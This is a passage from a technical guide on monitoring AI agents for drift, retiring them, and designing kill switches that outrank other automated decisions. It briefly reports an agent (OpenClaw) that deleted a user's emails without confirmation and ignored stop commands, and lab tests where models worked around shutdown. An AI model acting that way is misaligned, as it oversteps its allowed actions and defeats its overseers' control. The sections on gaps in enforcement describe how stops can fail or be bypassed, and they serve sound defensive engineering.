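The *population stability index* (PSI) compares the mix of cases now with the mix at the evaluation. Sort the cases into groups, and let qⱼ be the share of group j at the evaluation and pⱼ its share now. Then

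PSI = Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ) · ln(pⱼ / qⱼ)

The index is zero when the shares are equal and grows as they move apart. Suppose that a postal strike changes the shop's claims like this:

| Reason for claim | At evaluation | This week | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel missing | 40% | 63% | 0.104 |
| Item damaged | 30% | 18% | 0.061 |
| Wrong item | 20% | 14% | 0.021 |
| Changed mind | 10% | 5% | 0.035 |

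The total is 0.22. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes a common rule of thumb in which a substantial change starts at 0.25, so this one counts as small. *Metric Hub* (2026) sets the threshold at 0.2, so the same week counts as a significant change.

Neither cut-off depends on the number of cases, although chance alone moves the index more in a small sample. With four groups and only 50 claims, PSI would exceed 0.1 about one time in six even if nothing had changed. With 10,000 claims, a PSI of 0.001 is more than chance would usually produce, but far too small to matter. The index also becomes infinite if a group appears in one period and not the other, so a single claim with a new reason code would set off the alarm. The shop can avoid that by putting rare reasons into one group.

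PSI looks at one batch at a time, so a small, lasting change can stay below the threshold every week. A *cumulative sum* test, or CUSUM, carries evidence forward. E. S. Page published it in 1954, and researchers who study drift often use the name Page–Hinkley test, according to *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025). In the form given in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), each observation x gets a score

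Z = ln(f₁(x) / f₀(x))

where f₀ is the probability of x if nothing has changed and f₁ its probability after the change that the test should catch. The running total starts at zero and can't go below it:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + Zᵢ)

The alarm goes off when S reaches a threshold h.

Suppose staff audit 200 random refunds a day. In the evaluation, 2 percent of refunds were wrong, and the shop wants to detect a rise to 4 percent. Each wrong refund adds ln(0.04/0.02) = 0.693 to the total and each correct one subtracts 0.0206, so about 34 correct refunds offset one wrong one. With the threshold h set to 5, eight wrong refunds in quick succession trigger the alarm. Standard approximations give an average delay of about 530 audits, or just under three days, once the error rate has doubled. If the rate stays at 2 percent, a false alarm occurs about every 28,000 audits, or 140 days. A lower threshold would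 detect the rise sooner but make false alarms more frequent.

The test works less well for changes the shop didn't plan for. If the error rate rises only to 2.5 percent, the correct refunds pull the total down faster than the wrong ones push it up. Only a run of wrong refunds can then push the total to the threshold, and that takes more than three weeks on average. *Many Steps into One* (2026), which uses CUSUM to retire stored reasoning that agents reuse, notes that analyses of badly tuned tests usually assume the total still tends to rise after a change.

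Audits take a lot of resources, so some designs start with signals that require fewer. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies CUSUM to how surprising an agent's behaviour is on several channels. It reserves a language-model judge for escalation because each check requires a model call.

### False alarms across 200 artifacts

*Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) argues that owners must be able to set the rate of false alarms, because somebody has to respond to each one. If an organisation tests 200 artifacts every day, and each test has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, it can expect two false alarms a day, or 730 a year, and at least one on 87 percent of days.

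Real drift is probably much rarer. If one artifact in a thousand starts to go wrong on a given day, the organisation has one real case every five days. A test that catches 80 percent of such cases on the first day produces 0.16 true alarms a day, against two false ones. Only about 7 percent of the alarms are real, so a rule that retired an artifact at its first alarm would remove about 12 good artifacts for every bad one.

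Requiring three alarms in a row would nearly eliminate false retirements if the days were independent. Each artifact's daily chance of false retirement would be 0.01³, or one in a million, so 200 artifacts would produce one false retirement in about 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years. The requirement would also delay the retirement of faulty artifacts. A test that detects a real fault with 80 percent probability each day would take 4.8 days on average to raise three alarms in a row, compared with 1.25 days for one. For a subtle fault that the test detects only half the time, the average wait would grow from 2 days to 14.

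The days often aren't independent, because a test that compares the last seven days with the baseline shares six days of data with yesterday's test. An unusual Monday that causes one alarm will probably cause the next few. Suppose each artifact still has a false alarm on 1 percent of days, but an alarm has an 80 percent chance of recurring the next day. Then, on average, 0.4 new runs of alarms begin each day across the 200 artifacts, and 64 percent of them last at least three days. The rule would wrongly retire an artifact every four days instead of every 14 years.

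Using separate data for each day would remove that overlap, but the days would still be linked, because a postal strike can last a week and an agent's earlier actions affect its later inputs. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore suggests testing for a change in how each observation depends on the ones before it.

Artifacts can also fail the test together. If one language model judges all 200 and its provider changes it, all 200 can raise alarms on the same day and keep raising them, so the three-day rule gives no protection. To detect this, the organisation can keep a few old answers with known scores and have the judge rescore them every day. If those scores change too, the fault is in the judge. The runtime should also limit how many artifacts it may restrict or retire in a day without asking a person.

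### From an alarm to retirement

*Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a training chapter on a European Union code site, calls monitoring useless without a plan for how to react. 

The steps below run from mild to severe, and an urgent case can skip some of them.

| Step | What happens | In the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | The owner gets a message and the agent carries on | The owner learns that refunds are rising |
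| Restrict | The agent loses some permissions | Staff take over all refunds above $30 |
| Roll back | The runtime returns to an earlier version | The old tool description comes back |
| Quarantine | The runtime isolates the agent and keeps its records | Version 12 can't reach any tool |
| Drain | New work goes elsewhere while open work finishes | Version 13 or staff take new claims |
| Retire | The artifact leaves service for good | The shop withdraws version 12's credentials |

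A rollback reverses only the changes that the shop made itself. If a developer's new wording made refunds rise, restoring the old wording should help. If the carrier renamed a field, version 11 will fail just as version 12 did. (A rollback can also collide with an active kill order, which is a matter of precedence.)

*Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (Kang and Wang, 2026) puts these decisions in a registry, a catalogue of agents on Amazon's AgentCore platform. An agent starts as DRAFT and becomes APPROVED when it passes tests that include at least 90 percent correctness. It becomes PUBLISHED, and takes live work, after continued good results and a person's consent. The registry moves it to DEPRECATED if its scores fall, a better version passes, or it goes more than seven days without a test and then fails one. It becomes RETIRED once a grace period (30 days in the example) has ended, its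 users have moved off it and no traffic remains. A harmful output or data breach sends a published agent straight back to DRAFT.

Thirty days suits an agent that a better version has replaced, but it's far too long for one that overpays customers. The design also relies on hiding agents from the search that other agents use to find them. A program that already has a hidden agent's address could still call it, so the enforcement point also has to check the registry state.

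Kang and Wang tried the scheme on six agents with five prompts each. They only simulated the demotion, and they tested the seven-day rule by backdating records. One agent passed with 80 percent correctness although the rules require 90 percent, and the paper describes deprecated agents both as visible in searches and as excluded from them. Five prompts are too few to decide whether to retire an agent. If each answer is either right or wrong, an agent needs all five right to reach 90 percent. An agent that is right 98 percent of the time would fail about one test in ten, and one that is right 80 percent of the time would pass about one in three.

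The replacement also needs testing. In a *canary* release, a new version gets a small share of the work, and the runtime promotes it or rolls it back depending on the results. *ICAN-DEPLOY* (Qin, Boukhers and colleagues, 2026) describes a canary system for robots that run on language models. The system watches a new version for 30 seconds and rolls it back, either at once or at the end of that window, if violations exceed the threshold. It also rolls back if the monitoring software crashes. This worked in all 50 simulated crashes, whereas without the safeguard the unproven version stayed active every time.

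However, if the new version receives no traffic during the 30 seconds, the system promotes it. This default is deliberate, and one of the system's tests checks for it. In the shop, a canary with 5 percent of the traffic would take about 1,500 actions in that time. If none of them went wrong, the shop could be 95 percent confident that the error rate was below about 0.2 percent. But a skill for product recalls, which the shop might use twice a month, would almost certainly receive no traffic and go live untested. A safer rule would set a minimum number of cases and keep the old version until the new one has handled that many.

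Qin and colleagues also leave out cases waiting for a person's decision, because otherwise an operator's break could look like a fault. That makes sense for a short delay, but if the difficult cases are the ones that go to people, the test may end before any of them are counted. Even with traffic, 30 seconds is too short to reveal a refund that turns out to be wrong three weeks later.

Qin and colleagues' system bases an agent's identity on the names of its abilities, and the identity stays the same when the versions change. They acknowledge that two versions with the same identity may behave quite differently. An order to retire a faulty artifact must therefore specify the version, or it could remove a working version along with the faulty one.

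*Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* recommends preparing for retirement by listing everything that feeds the system or uses its output, telling the people affected, and, if the work is critical, running the old and new systems side by side for a while. The shop's list includes the reports that count refunds and the launch flags that could bring version 12 back. The shop also needs to decide what to do with old customer data, since it may have to delete some and keep some for its accounts.

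### Whether retirement should be automatic

The argument for automatic retirement is speed, since a person may take hours to respond to an alarm at 3 a.m. But an alarm is weak evidence for a permanent decision.

Drift can be harmless. During the postal strike, PSI reaches 0.22 while the share of wrong refunds may stay at 2 percent. Retiring version 12 would send the claims to staff in their busiest week. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) proposes testing only for a rise in a chosen measure of harm, such as the error rate. Its method controls the false-alarm rate even if owners check the results continuously.

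Harm can also occur without drift. If version 12 has always refused valid claims from customers who write in Welsh, the mistake is part of the baseline, so there is no drift to detect. One of Kang and Wang's models scored 0.73 for helpfulness on single questions, above the required 0.70, but only 0.22 in longer conversations. A monitor that kept repeating the single questions would have shown a stable, acceptable score.

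Measuring harm directly takes time because the correct answer may arrive late. If a "missing" parcel turns up after three weeks, the audit can't count that refund as wrong until then, and the three-day delay in the CUSUM example becomes more than three weeks. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) replaces the true errors with estimates from a second model, adjusts the alarm threshold to allow for imperfect estimates, and reports that this worked on several real datasets. For the refund agent, the method's success would depend on whether the second model could recognise a kind of fraud it had never seen.

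Finally, the replacement may be worse. Restoring version 11 may take less work than finishing version 13, but the shop tested version 11 against last year's website and fraud. Before switching, the shop should run versions 11 and 12 on the same recent claims. If version 12 now gets 3 percent wrong and version 11 gets 5 percent, retiring version 12 would increase the harm even though it has drifted.

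It is probably best to automate the steps that are easy to undo and leave retirement to a person. An alarm at 3 a.m. could lower the refund limit to $30 at once, and if the alarm is false, some customers would wait a few extra hours. The owner would decide in the morning whether to repair, replace or retire version 12. SKILL.nb's rule that crossing a threshold starts a review fits this approach. Automatic retirement makes sense when there is little left to judge, such as when the provider has withdrawn the model or nobody has used or claimed an artifact for months. A mistaken emergency stop also does harm, which affects who should have the authority to order one.

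### When the monitor is blind

A monitor that raises no alarm may have found nothing wrong, may have received no data, or may not be working, as happened with Oswal and Cadeddu's record checker. Each week, the shop can test the monitor by feeding it a batch with a known fault. If the batch doesn't set off an alarm, the monitor is broken.

Even a working monitor misses some stale skills. SkillGuard missed 10 of 22 in its live scan, and nothing in its design would have stopped those ten from running for years. A 90-day expiry date would cut that time to 45 days on average. An expiry date also covers the product-recall skill, which produces too little data for any of these tests. Because renewal requires fresh evidence, the shop would have to test that skill on made-up recalls before extending the date.

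Slow drift can get past both controls if each renewal resets the baseline. Suppose the share of wrong refunds starts at 2 percent and rises by 0.4 percentage points every quarter. No quarter looks much worse than the one before, but after five quarters the share has doubled to 4 percent. The shop should therefore compare the results at each renewal with the original evaluation as well as the latest one, and set a fixed maximum error rate.

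## How the kill switch is ranked above every other decision

A kill switch has to override every other automated decision, or the restart routine could restart an agent seconds after someone orders it to stop. *Precedence* is the rule that determines which of two conflicting decisions takes effect. Machine builders long ago gave the red emergency-stop button precedence over a machine's other controls.

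### The emergency stop on machines

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the current edition of ISO 13850, is the international standard for these buttons and requires the stop to "override all other functions and operations in all operating modes of the machine". For electrical equipment, it refers designers to IEC 60204-1, which gives the stop the same priority. One person must be able to trigger the stop with a single action, without having to weigh the consequences first.

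While the stop is active, no start command may affect the halted operations. A person must reset the stop deliberately, and the reset must not restart the machine, which takes a separate command. The override goes back at least to the first edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (1996), which ruled out any start command, "intended, unintended or unexpected", until someone had reset the stop. The second edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006), lists a manual reset among its main changes.

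European Union law uses the same ranking. Under the Machinery Regulation, the operating mode an operator selects overrides every other mode except the emergency stop. A machine in automatic mode may restart by itself after an ordinary stoppage if that is safe, but after an emergency stop someone has to disengage the emergency stop device first.

The override has a limit. ISO forbids the stop to impair other protective functions, such as those that release trapped people or put out fires. The shop needs a similar list of programs that keep running during a stop. It would include the log, the fraud filter that blocks suspicious payouts, and the page where customers can reach staff. The list should be short, and the shop should fix it in advance, because every program on it can still act in an emergency. (Whether steps that undo half-finished refunds belong on it is a question about unfinished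 work.)

### The rule as an algorithm

For an AI agent, the enforcement point can apply the same ranking to every proposed action:

1. Read the list of active stops. If the list is unavailable, refuse.
2. If a global stop is active, or a narrower stop matches this action, refuse and give the reason "stopped".
3. If the permission, the credential or the evaluation has expired, refuse and give the reason "expired".
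4. If the owners have retired the artifact, refuse and give the reason "retired".
5. Otherwise, return the verdict of the ordinary policy.

A narrower stop matches an action if it names the agent, its version, its session, or the person or organisation it acts for. It must also match if the action relies on permissions that a stopped agent passed on. AEGIS's *Revocation and Kill-Switch Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a security agent that passed one of its permissions to a second agent, which reads network logs, and that an attacker has taken over through planted instructions. Killing the first agent also withdraws that permission from the second agent and from any agents further down the chain, but the second agent keeps the permissions it holds in its own right. Step 2 therefore has to check where the permission for an action came from as well as which agent is acting.

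Let S mean that a matching stop is active, E that something has expired, R that the artifact is retired, and P that the ordinary policy allows the action. Then

action runs = (not S) and (not E) and (not R) and P

The result of "and" doesn't depend on the order of its terms. The table covers the eight cases in which the policy allows the action. In the other eight, the policy refuses, so the action never runs.

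| Stop active | Expired | Retired | Action runs | Reason, checking stop, expiry, retirement | Reason, checking in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Yes | None | None |
| Yes | No | No | No | Stopped | Stopped |
| No | Yes | No | No | Expired | Expired |
| No | No | Yes | No | Retired | Retired |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | Stopped | Expired |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | Stopped | Retired |
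| No | Yes | Yes | No | Expired | Retired |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Stopped | Retired |

The request is refused in either order, but the order changes the reason given, and other software reacts to that reason. An agent that receives "expired" will usually request a new credential and try again, whereas "stopped" should make it wait. Checking the stop first also avoids side effects. If a policy engine runs first, it might put a claim in a manager's approval queue or use up a single-use permit, and the later stop check would refuse the refund without reversing either.

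The equivalence holds only if every refusal is final and nothing changes while the enforcement point works through the list. If a stop arrives between step 2 and the payment, the system has to deal with an action already under way.

### Decisions that can defeat a stop

Precedence matters once a permission can cancel a refusal. Suppose the shop has promised always to refund recalled products, and a developer writes a rule to guarantee it. During a global stop, that rule requires the refund and the stop forbids it. Under the algorithm above, the stop wins, but only if the software actually implements the algorithm.

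Launching another instance or promoting a new version isn't a tool call, so it may never pass through the enforcement point that checks tool calls. The components that make these decisions need to check the stop list themselves.

The ranking also determines who can lift the stop. If the runtime can clear the stop list during routine clean-up, it can override the person who ordered the stop. The runtime may add a stop automatically, but only an authorised person may remove one.

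### Three ways to build the rule

The simplest design checks the kill switch separately, before the policy engine runs. Schneider Electric's *Implementation of safety requirements from applicable standards* describes a similar approach for factory controls, instructing builders to give the emergency-stop command priority over all others and to have the safety controller process it in every cycle. For the refund agent, a cycle corresponds to one proposed action, so the check would run 1,000 times a second across the fleet.

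Some policy engines cannot enforce a stop on their own. The engine in Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* stores nothing between calls that could affect a later verdict, so the program that runs the agent has to send it a complete snapshot of the situation every time. To enforce a stop ordered earlier, that program must either check for the stop itself or include it in every snapshot.

Another design puts the stop inside the policy engine and combines rules by *deny-overrides*, in which a single refusal overrides any number of permissions. XACML, an established standard for access rules, offers this as one of several combining methods. Cedar, Amazon's policy language, always uses it, allowing an action only if at least one "permit" rule and no "forbid" rule matches. The ACR standard for agent runtimes extends the idea to four outcomes, ranked DENY over ESCALATE over MODIFY over ALLOW,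 and the highest-ranked outcome that any rule returns takes effect. If one rule sends a $500 refund to a manager and the stop rule denies it, the refund is denied and the manager cannot approve it.

The third design gives the stop a high number. *Kill Switch*, a documentation page for a toolkit called governance-sdk, describes an engine that evaluates rules in order of priority, with the highest number winning. A kill command inserts a blocking rule at priority 999. It also marks the agent as quarantined in storage and logs a critical event. A fleet-wide version blocks every agent in the same process. (Reaching agents in other processes takes a separate service.)

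All three designs give the right answer when everything works. They differ in how they fail.

The toolkit's documentation calls 999 the highest priority, but the kill switch outranks every other rule only if nobody can give a rule the number 1,000. If the developer who made the recall promise could do so, recall refunds would continue during an emergency. A safer engine would reject any ordinary rule numbered 999 or higher. Numbering conventions also vary, and in many firewalls the lowest number takes priority, so a rule numbered 999 would be among the weakest. Deny-overrides and the separate check avoid these problems because they don't use numbers.

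Some engines use first-match evaluation, which applies the first rule that matches and ignores the rest. If the list begins with "allow refunds under $30" and the stop rule comes further down, small refunds continue. XACML lets users choose this method and also nest groups of rules, each with its own combining method. A stop inside a deny-overrides group can therefore still be overridden if the outer group lets any permission override a denial. Someone checking the stop rule would have to read the whole structure around it.

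Cedar skips any rule that produces an error. Suppose the stop rule forbids a refund when a field called "stop" is true, and a program sends a request without that field. The rule produces an error, Cedar skips it, and the refund goes ahead if another rule permits it. The remedy is to forbid the refund unless the request includes a field confirming that no stop is active, so that a missing field causes a refusal.

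In XACML, an error can produce the result "indeterminate", and the enforcement point's settings determine what happens next. A deny-biased enforcement point refuses the action, while a permit-biased one allows anything that isn't explicitly denied. Microsoft's engine returns "deny" when it hits a runtime error. A separate check that runs before the policy engine will already have refused a stopped agent's action by the time the engine fails. This check depends on the stop list, so step 1 refuses the action when the list is unavailable.

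None of the three designs can block an action that bypasses its engine. In governance-sdk, the enforce() function blocks actions, according to the toolkit's *Kill Switch* reference. Code that calls the payment service without first calling enforce() would keep working after a kill. If 2 percent of the refund agent's actions took such a path, 1,200 a minute would continue. The best protection is to give the payment key only to the enforcement point, so that the payment service rejects requests from anywhere else.

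A separate check is probably the best main control, because it takes only a few lines of code and staff can test it without understanding the rest of the policy. A deny-overrides rule in the engine is a good backup. Both should read the same stop list, since two lists could differ on which agents the shop has stopped.

### Moving the stop order to the front

Ranking the kill switch above every other decision doesn't help while the stop order is waiting in a queue. AEGIS addresses this in four requirements, REV-020 to REV-023.

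REV-020 and REV-021 cover the three kinds of target: an agent, a session, or a principal (a person or organisation that agents act for). In each case the system denies the target's actions, ends its sessions and revokes the permissions it has passed on. None of the three is explicitly global. The shop could stop every agent by naming itself as the principal, provided they all act on its behalf. That stop would miss an agent that a contractor had registered under the contractor's own name, so a separate global setting is safer.

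REV-022 makes activating the kill switch the highest-priority operation. Activation must not wait behind ordinary policy evaluations, and nobody may defer it. Suppose the policy engine handles 1,000 requests a second, and a runaway agent has built up a backlog of 60,000. A stop order at the back of that queue would not take effect for a minute. The delay grows with the backlog, so a stop order would take longest when an agent is most out of control. The shop can avoid this by giving stop orders their own connection and reserved computing capacity.

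Many companies freeze changes to their systems during a big sale, or apply new settings in a batch every few minutes. A stop order has to bypass both practices because it can't be deferred.

REV-023 requires a record marked CRITICAL that contains the target and its type, the person who authorised the stop and the reason. In AEGIS's example, every later refusal refers to this record. A developer who finds thousands of failed refunds in the log can then see that somebody ordered a stop, and won't try to repair the payment service. If two people give the same order, the second order also succeeds, and the system records the duplicate.

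But the AEGIS draft also requires authorisation for a kill order, because an attacker who could give one could shut down the shop's agents. It suggests that a senior person might have to confirm the order. If confirmation took ten minutes, the refund agent would take another 600,000 actions in the meantime, so the wait would amount to a deferral. The shop could keep both protections by immediately checking the sender against a short list, stopping the agents, and then asking the senior person to confirm.

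### The refund agent under a global stop

At 14:00 the shop's bank calls about the fraud ring and its double-payment sentence, and the person on duty orders a global stop. The shop's other automation wasn't designed to account for the fraud, so each part of it now classifies the stopped service as one that needs intervention.

| What the runtime tries | Why it looks reasonable | What must refuse it |
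|---|---|---|
| Retry a payment that timed out at 13:59 | The settings allow two more attempts | The enforcement point in front of the payment service |
| Fail over to the second model provider | The usual route has gone quiet | The router, and the enforcement point on the new route |
| Scale up from 500 instances to 800 | Unanswered claims are piling up | The scheduler that launches instances |
| Promote version 13 | It has caused no errors | The release controller, which decides which version is live |
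| Roll back to version 11 | Version 12 looks unhealthy | The release controller |
| Use a permit from ten seconds earlier | Its signature and dates are valid | The software that carries out the payment |
| Renew a 10-minute credential | It is about to lapse | The identity service |
| Restart a crashed process | The process has gone down | The supervisor, which restarts crashed processes |

If the runtime treats the refusal as an ordinary failure and retries, 500 instances may keep repeating their last step and flood the enforcement point. If it saves the failed payments for later, all of them, including the fraudulent ones, may go out as soon as someone releases the stop. The runtime should set these tasks aside when it receives the reason "stopped", and the policy engine should evaluate each one again after the release.

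The stop itself triggers scaling and failover, because unanswered claims pile up and the agent stops using the route. The stop therefore has to cover the refund agent wherever it runs. If it covered only the addresses of the 500 existing instances, the 300 new ones could still pay refunds.

A global stop can also cause a release controller to promote a new version by mistake. The canary system of Qin and colleagues promotes a new version if it receives no traffic during its 30-second trial. No version receives traffic during a global stop, so a controller with that rule would promote version 13 after 30 seconds. The controller should pause the trial when the stop begins and restart it from zero after the stop ends.

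A rollback installs the old version and then starts it. The shop can safely install version 11 during the stop so that it is ready, as long as nothing starts it. A stop on version 12 alone would let version 11 start. That is correct if version 12 introduced the fault, but the fraudsters' sentence may work just as well on version 11. Unless the person on duty knows which versions have the fault, the stop should cover all of them.

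The policy engine issued the cached permit at 13:59:50 for 30 seconds, so it remains valid until 14:00:20. A valid signature therefore isn't enough, and the software that makes the payment must check the stop list as well as the permit. Permits like Fatmi's lapse when the system's state changes. If the shop makes the stop list part of that state, adding a stop cancels every outstanding permit at once.

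If the stop order doesn't reach an instance's enforcement point, the backup is to refuse to renew the instance's credential, which then expires within ten minutes.

A supervisor that treats the stop as a crash wastes computing capacity even if no refund goes out. If it restarted the shop's 500 instances every ten seconds and each one shut down again when it detected the stop, there would be 180,000 pointless restarts an hour.

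The enforcement point is the backstop for most rows of the table. Even if the scheduler launches 300 extra instances against the order, they can't pay anyone, but they can still run up a bill by sending prompts to the model provider. Microsoft's specification also has an enforcement point just before the model receives a prompt, and checking the stop there would prevent that cost. The shop can test the arrangement in a copy of its system by activating a global stop and then triggering all eight attempts.

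### Why the stop must stay active until someone releases it

A halted agent makes no mistakes, so the monitors show double refunds and policy violations falling to zero within minutes of the stop. A runtime that lifted the stop after five minutes without errors would therefore lift every stop after five minutes, whether or not anyone had fixed the fault. Releasing the agent requires other evidence, such as a test showing that the fraudsters' sentence no longer works.

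The stop must also survive a restart of the software that enforces it. The Machinery Regulation, on EUR-Lex, requires that a machine not start unexpectedly when its power or network connection fails or returns, and that nothing prevent it from stopping if someone has already given the command. A stop held only in a program's memory is lost when the program restarts, so the shop should write it to permanent storage, and each enforcement point should read the stored list before it accepts its first action.

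Several stops can be active at once. Suppose the fraud team orders a global stop at 14:00, and at 14:10 an engineer who has found a separate fault orders a stop on version 12. At 15:00 the fraud team releases its stop. Version 12 should stay halted, because the engineer's reason still applies. If the runtime stored a single on/off setting, the fraud team would have switched version 12 back on without knowing about the second fault. The 1996 ISO standard has an equivalent rule for stop buttons: a machine can't restart until someone has reset every pressed button.

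The designs differ in what a release restores. In governance-sdk, a "revive" command removes the blocking rule and the agent continues under normal policy. AEGIS never reactivates a killed agent's identity. After the repair, the operator issues a new identity, grants new permissions and opens a new session. This takes more work, but it makes old credentials and unfinished sessions useless, including any that an attacker had copied. The stricter approach suits an agent that someone may have taken over. After a false alarm, creating 500 new identities would improve security very little, and reviving the old ones is reasonable if the shop has checked the tasks that were waiting.

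### Whether one absolute rule is too crude

The fraud affects double payments, but the global stop also halts order lookups and emails to honest customers. Tallam argues that allow and deny are too few outcomes for agents and proposes six others: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll back. Here the runtime could narrow the agent's permissions to allow order lookups but not payments.

A rough calculation with invented figures shows when that would be better. Suppose the person on duty thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the bank's report is right. If it is, the fraud costs $10,000 a minute. A full stop costs $500 a minute in delays. Narrowing costs $50 a minute and prevents 80 percent of the fraud loss if it blocks the right actions, but none of it otherwise.

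| Response | Expected cost per minute |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | $2,000 |
| Full stop | $500 |
| Narrow, certain to block the right actions | $450 |
| Narrow, 50 percent likely to block the right actions | $1,250 |

A narrower restriction beats a full stop only if the person imposing it is at least 97 percent sure that it blocks the right actions. Few people could be that sure early in an incident, but they may be an hour later, when engineers have found the fault. The shop can then replace the global stop with a narrower restriction. Unlike a full stop, a graded response depends on a diagnosis, which takes time. ISO's requirement that nobody should have to think through the effects before pressing the button rests on similar reasoning.

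Graded responses can also conflict with each other. One rule may narrow an agent's permissions while another modifies the action and a third defers it. Tallam's six outcomes form 15 pairs, and the runtime needs a table that specifies how to handle each pair. A stop that overrides all six doesn't depend on that table, so it still works if the table contains a mistake.

The two approaches are compatible if the graded responses are part of the ordinary policy in step 5 and the stop overrides them. A stop can also be limited to one area and still override every other decision within it. ISO lets a stop button cover one section of a machine, a whole machine or a group of machines, and it allows smaller zones where stopping everything would create new hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily. The shop could have separate stops for payments, the refund agent and all agents.

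The objection is strongest when the stop is the only control an organisation has. *Kill Switch* suggests using the switch when an agent spends too much on its model, and during the rollback of a faulty version. A spending limit and an ordinary rollback would handle these cases with less disruption. If staff expect every use of the switch to halt the business, they may hesitate in a real emergency. ISO and the Machinery Regulation therefore forbid using the emergency stop in place of other safeguards.

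For some systems, a plain halt is the wrong response. The regulation does not require an emergency stop on machines where it would not reduce the risk. The cold-store agent may be a similar case. Its stop order should still override every other decision by the agent or the runtime, but it should switch the cooling to its fallback setting instead of turning it off.

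## How a stop reaches every running agent

A kill switch overrides the runtime's other decisions only at enforcement points that have received the stop order. When the person on duty orders a global stop at 14:00, the order has to reach the enforcement point of each of the 500 refund instances and anything those instances have started elsewhere. Until the order reaches an instance's enforcement point, that instance can keep paying refunds.

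### Why the switch sits outside the agent

The obvious way to stop an agent is to type "stop" in the chat, but this works only if the agent obeys.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, reported on X that an open-source agent called OpenClaw was deleting her emails, although she had told it to confirm before acting. The agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Yue said it lost her instruction during context compaction, when software shortens the earlier part of a long session so that the model can continue (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1542*). According to ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher's Emails* (2026), the agent did not stop when she sent stop commands from her phone. She had to run to the computer to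 halt it.

The accounts differ on the damage. *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026) reports more than 200 deleted emails, and *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (OECD, 2026) reports hundreds, while the AI Incident Database says only that the agent tried to delete them. All three accounts rest on Yue's own posts, so the compaction explanation is her diagnosis. The main lesson, that messages failed to stop the agent but access to the machine worked, doesn't depend on that diagnosis.

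A stop message in the chat can fail at several points. The model doesn't read it until its next turn, and by then the runtime may have carried out a batch of tool calls from the previous turn. The model then has to give the message more weight than its task and any planted instructions. If the process has hung, the model can't read the message. In some laboratory tests, models have worked around attempts to shut them down.

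Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in interim advice from August 2026, suggests repeating critical instructions during long tasks because compaction may remove them, but warns against relying on prompts alone.

Oswal and Cadeddu accept checks inside an agent's process if the agent has a small, fixed set of actions, works only with systems its owner trusts, and never has to prove to outsiders what it did. Even then, the kill switch belongs outside the process.

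### How an enforcement point learns about a stop

An enforcement point can look up the list of active stops before every action, fetch it at intervals (*polling*), or wait for a central service to send each new stop (*pushing*).

Oswal and Cadeddu's system looks up whether an agent has been stopped as part of the request that the agent already sends to a central service before each action. A stop therefore takes effect at the agent's next action, without waiting for its credential to expire. The lookup delays every action, so it has to be fast. They add that operators hesitate to use a slow kill switch.

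The choice is harder if each instance has its own enforcement point and the stop list is stored elsewhere. The table compares the methods for the refund fleet, assuming that 2 percent of pushed messages never arrive and the rest take one second.

| Method | Messages a second before any stop | Average actions after the order | Most actions after the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up before every action | 2,000 | Only those already approved | Only those already approved |
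| Poll every 30 seconds | 33 | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| Push | Almost none | 980, plus 20 a second until someone notices | No limit |
| Push, and poll every 30 seconds | 33 | About 1,300 | 30,000 |

Polling alone is slow because an enforcement point that polled just before 14:00 won't poll again for 30 seconds. A push reaches 490 instances quickly but misses the other ten, which keep running if there is no polling. When both are used, those ten receive the stop at their next poll, after 15 seconds on average. If the whole push channel fails, polling still limits the damage to 30,000 actions.

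AEGIS's draft *AIAM-1* (2026) also recommends pushing stop orders and advises against relying on polling alone. It requires operators to publish the longest time a stop can take to apply everywhere, and to have a way to verify that it has been applied. The shop could make each enforcement point acknowledge the order and treat the stop as incomplete until all 500 have replied. It could also run a harmless test agent against every enforcement point, stop it, and record when any of them last accepted one of its actions.

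A central authorisation service can have the same problem, because it usually runs on several servers and each may hold its own copy of the stop list. AEGIS warns that one server may refuse an agent while another still lets it act. Retries make this worse. If one server in ten has an old copy and each attempt goes to a random server, an agent that tries ten times has a 65 percent chance of reaching an outdated server at least once. Oswal and Cadeddu note that a person who is refused reads the error and stops, whereas an agent may keep trying.

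### How much an agent can do before the stop arrives

The *propagation delay* is the time from the stop order until no enforcement point accepts the stopped agent's actions. In the worst case, every enforcement point keeps accepting actions until the end of that delay. The number of actions after the order is then

A = N · r · D

where N is the number of running agents, r is the number of actions each takes per second, and D is the propagation delay in seconds. For the refund agent, N is 500 and r is 2, so a delay of 30 seconds allows 30,000 actions. AEGIS sets a ceiling of 60 seconds for kill switches, which would allow 60,000.

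AEGIS calls this 60-second limit non-negotiable, arguing that an agent that runs for minutes after a kill order is ungoverned. But the draft also bars anyone from using a revoked permission for an action that hadn't taken effect when the permission was revoked. A system that used the full 60 seconds while stopping an agent would break that rule with every action it accepted in that time. Checking one authoritative list before every action comes closest to meeting both requirements.

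A ceiling in seconds also allows some agents far more actions than others. A research assistant that takes one action a minute would take about one more action in 60 seconds. Suppose one in 20 of the refund fleet's actions is a payment, and the shop could tolerate 100 wrong payments after a stop order. The fleet would then make 50 payments a second, so the delay couldn't exceed two seconds. It therefore makes more sense for owners to decide how many actions (A) they can tolerate and work out the delay (D) from D = A/(N · r).

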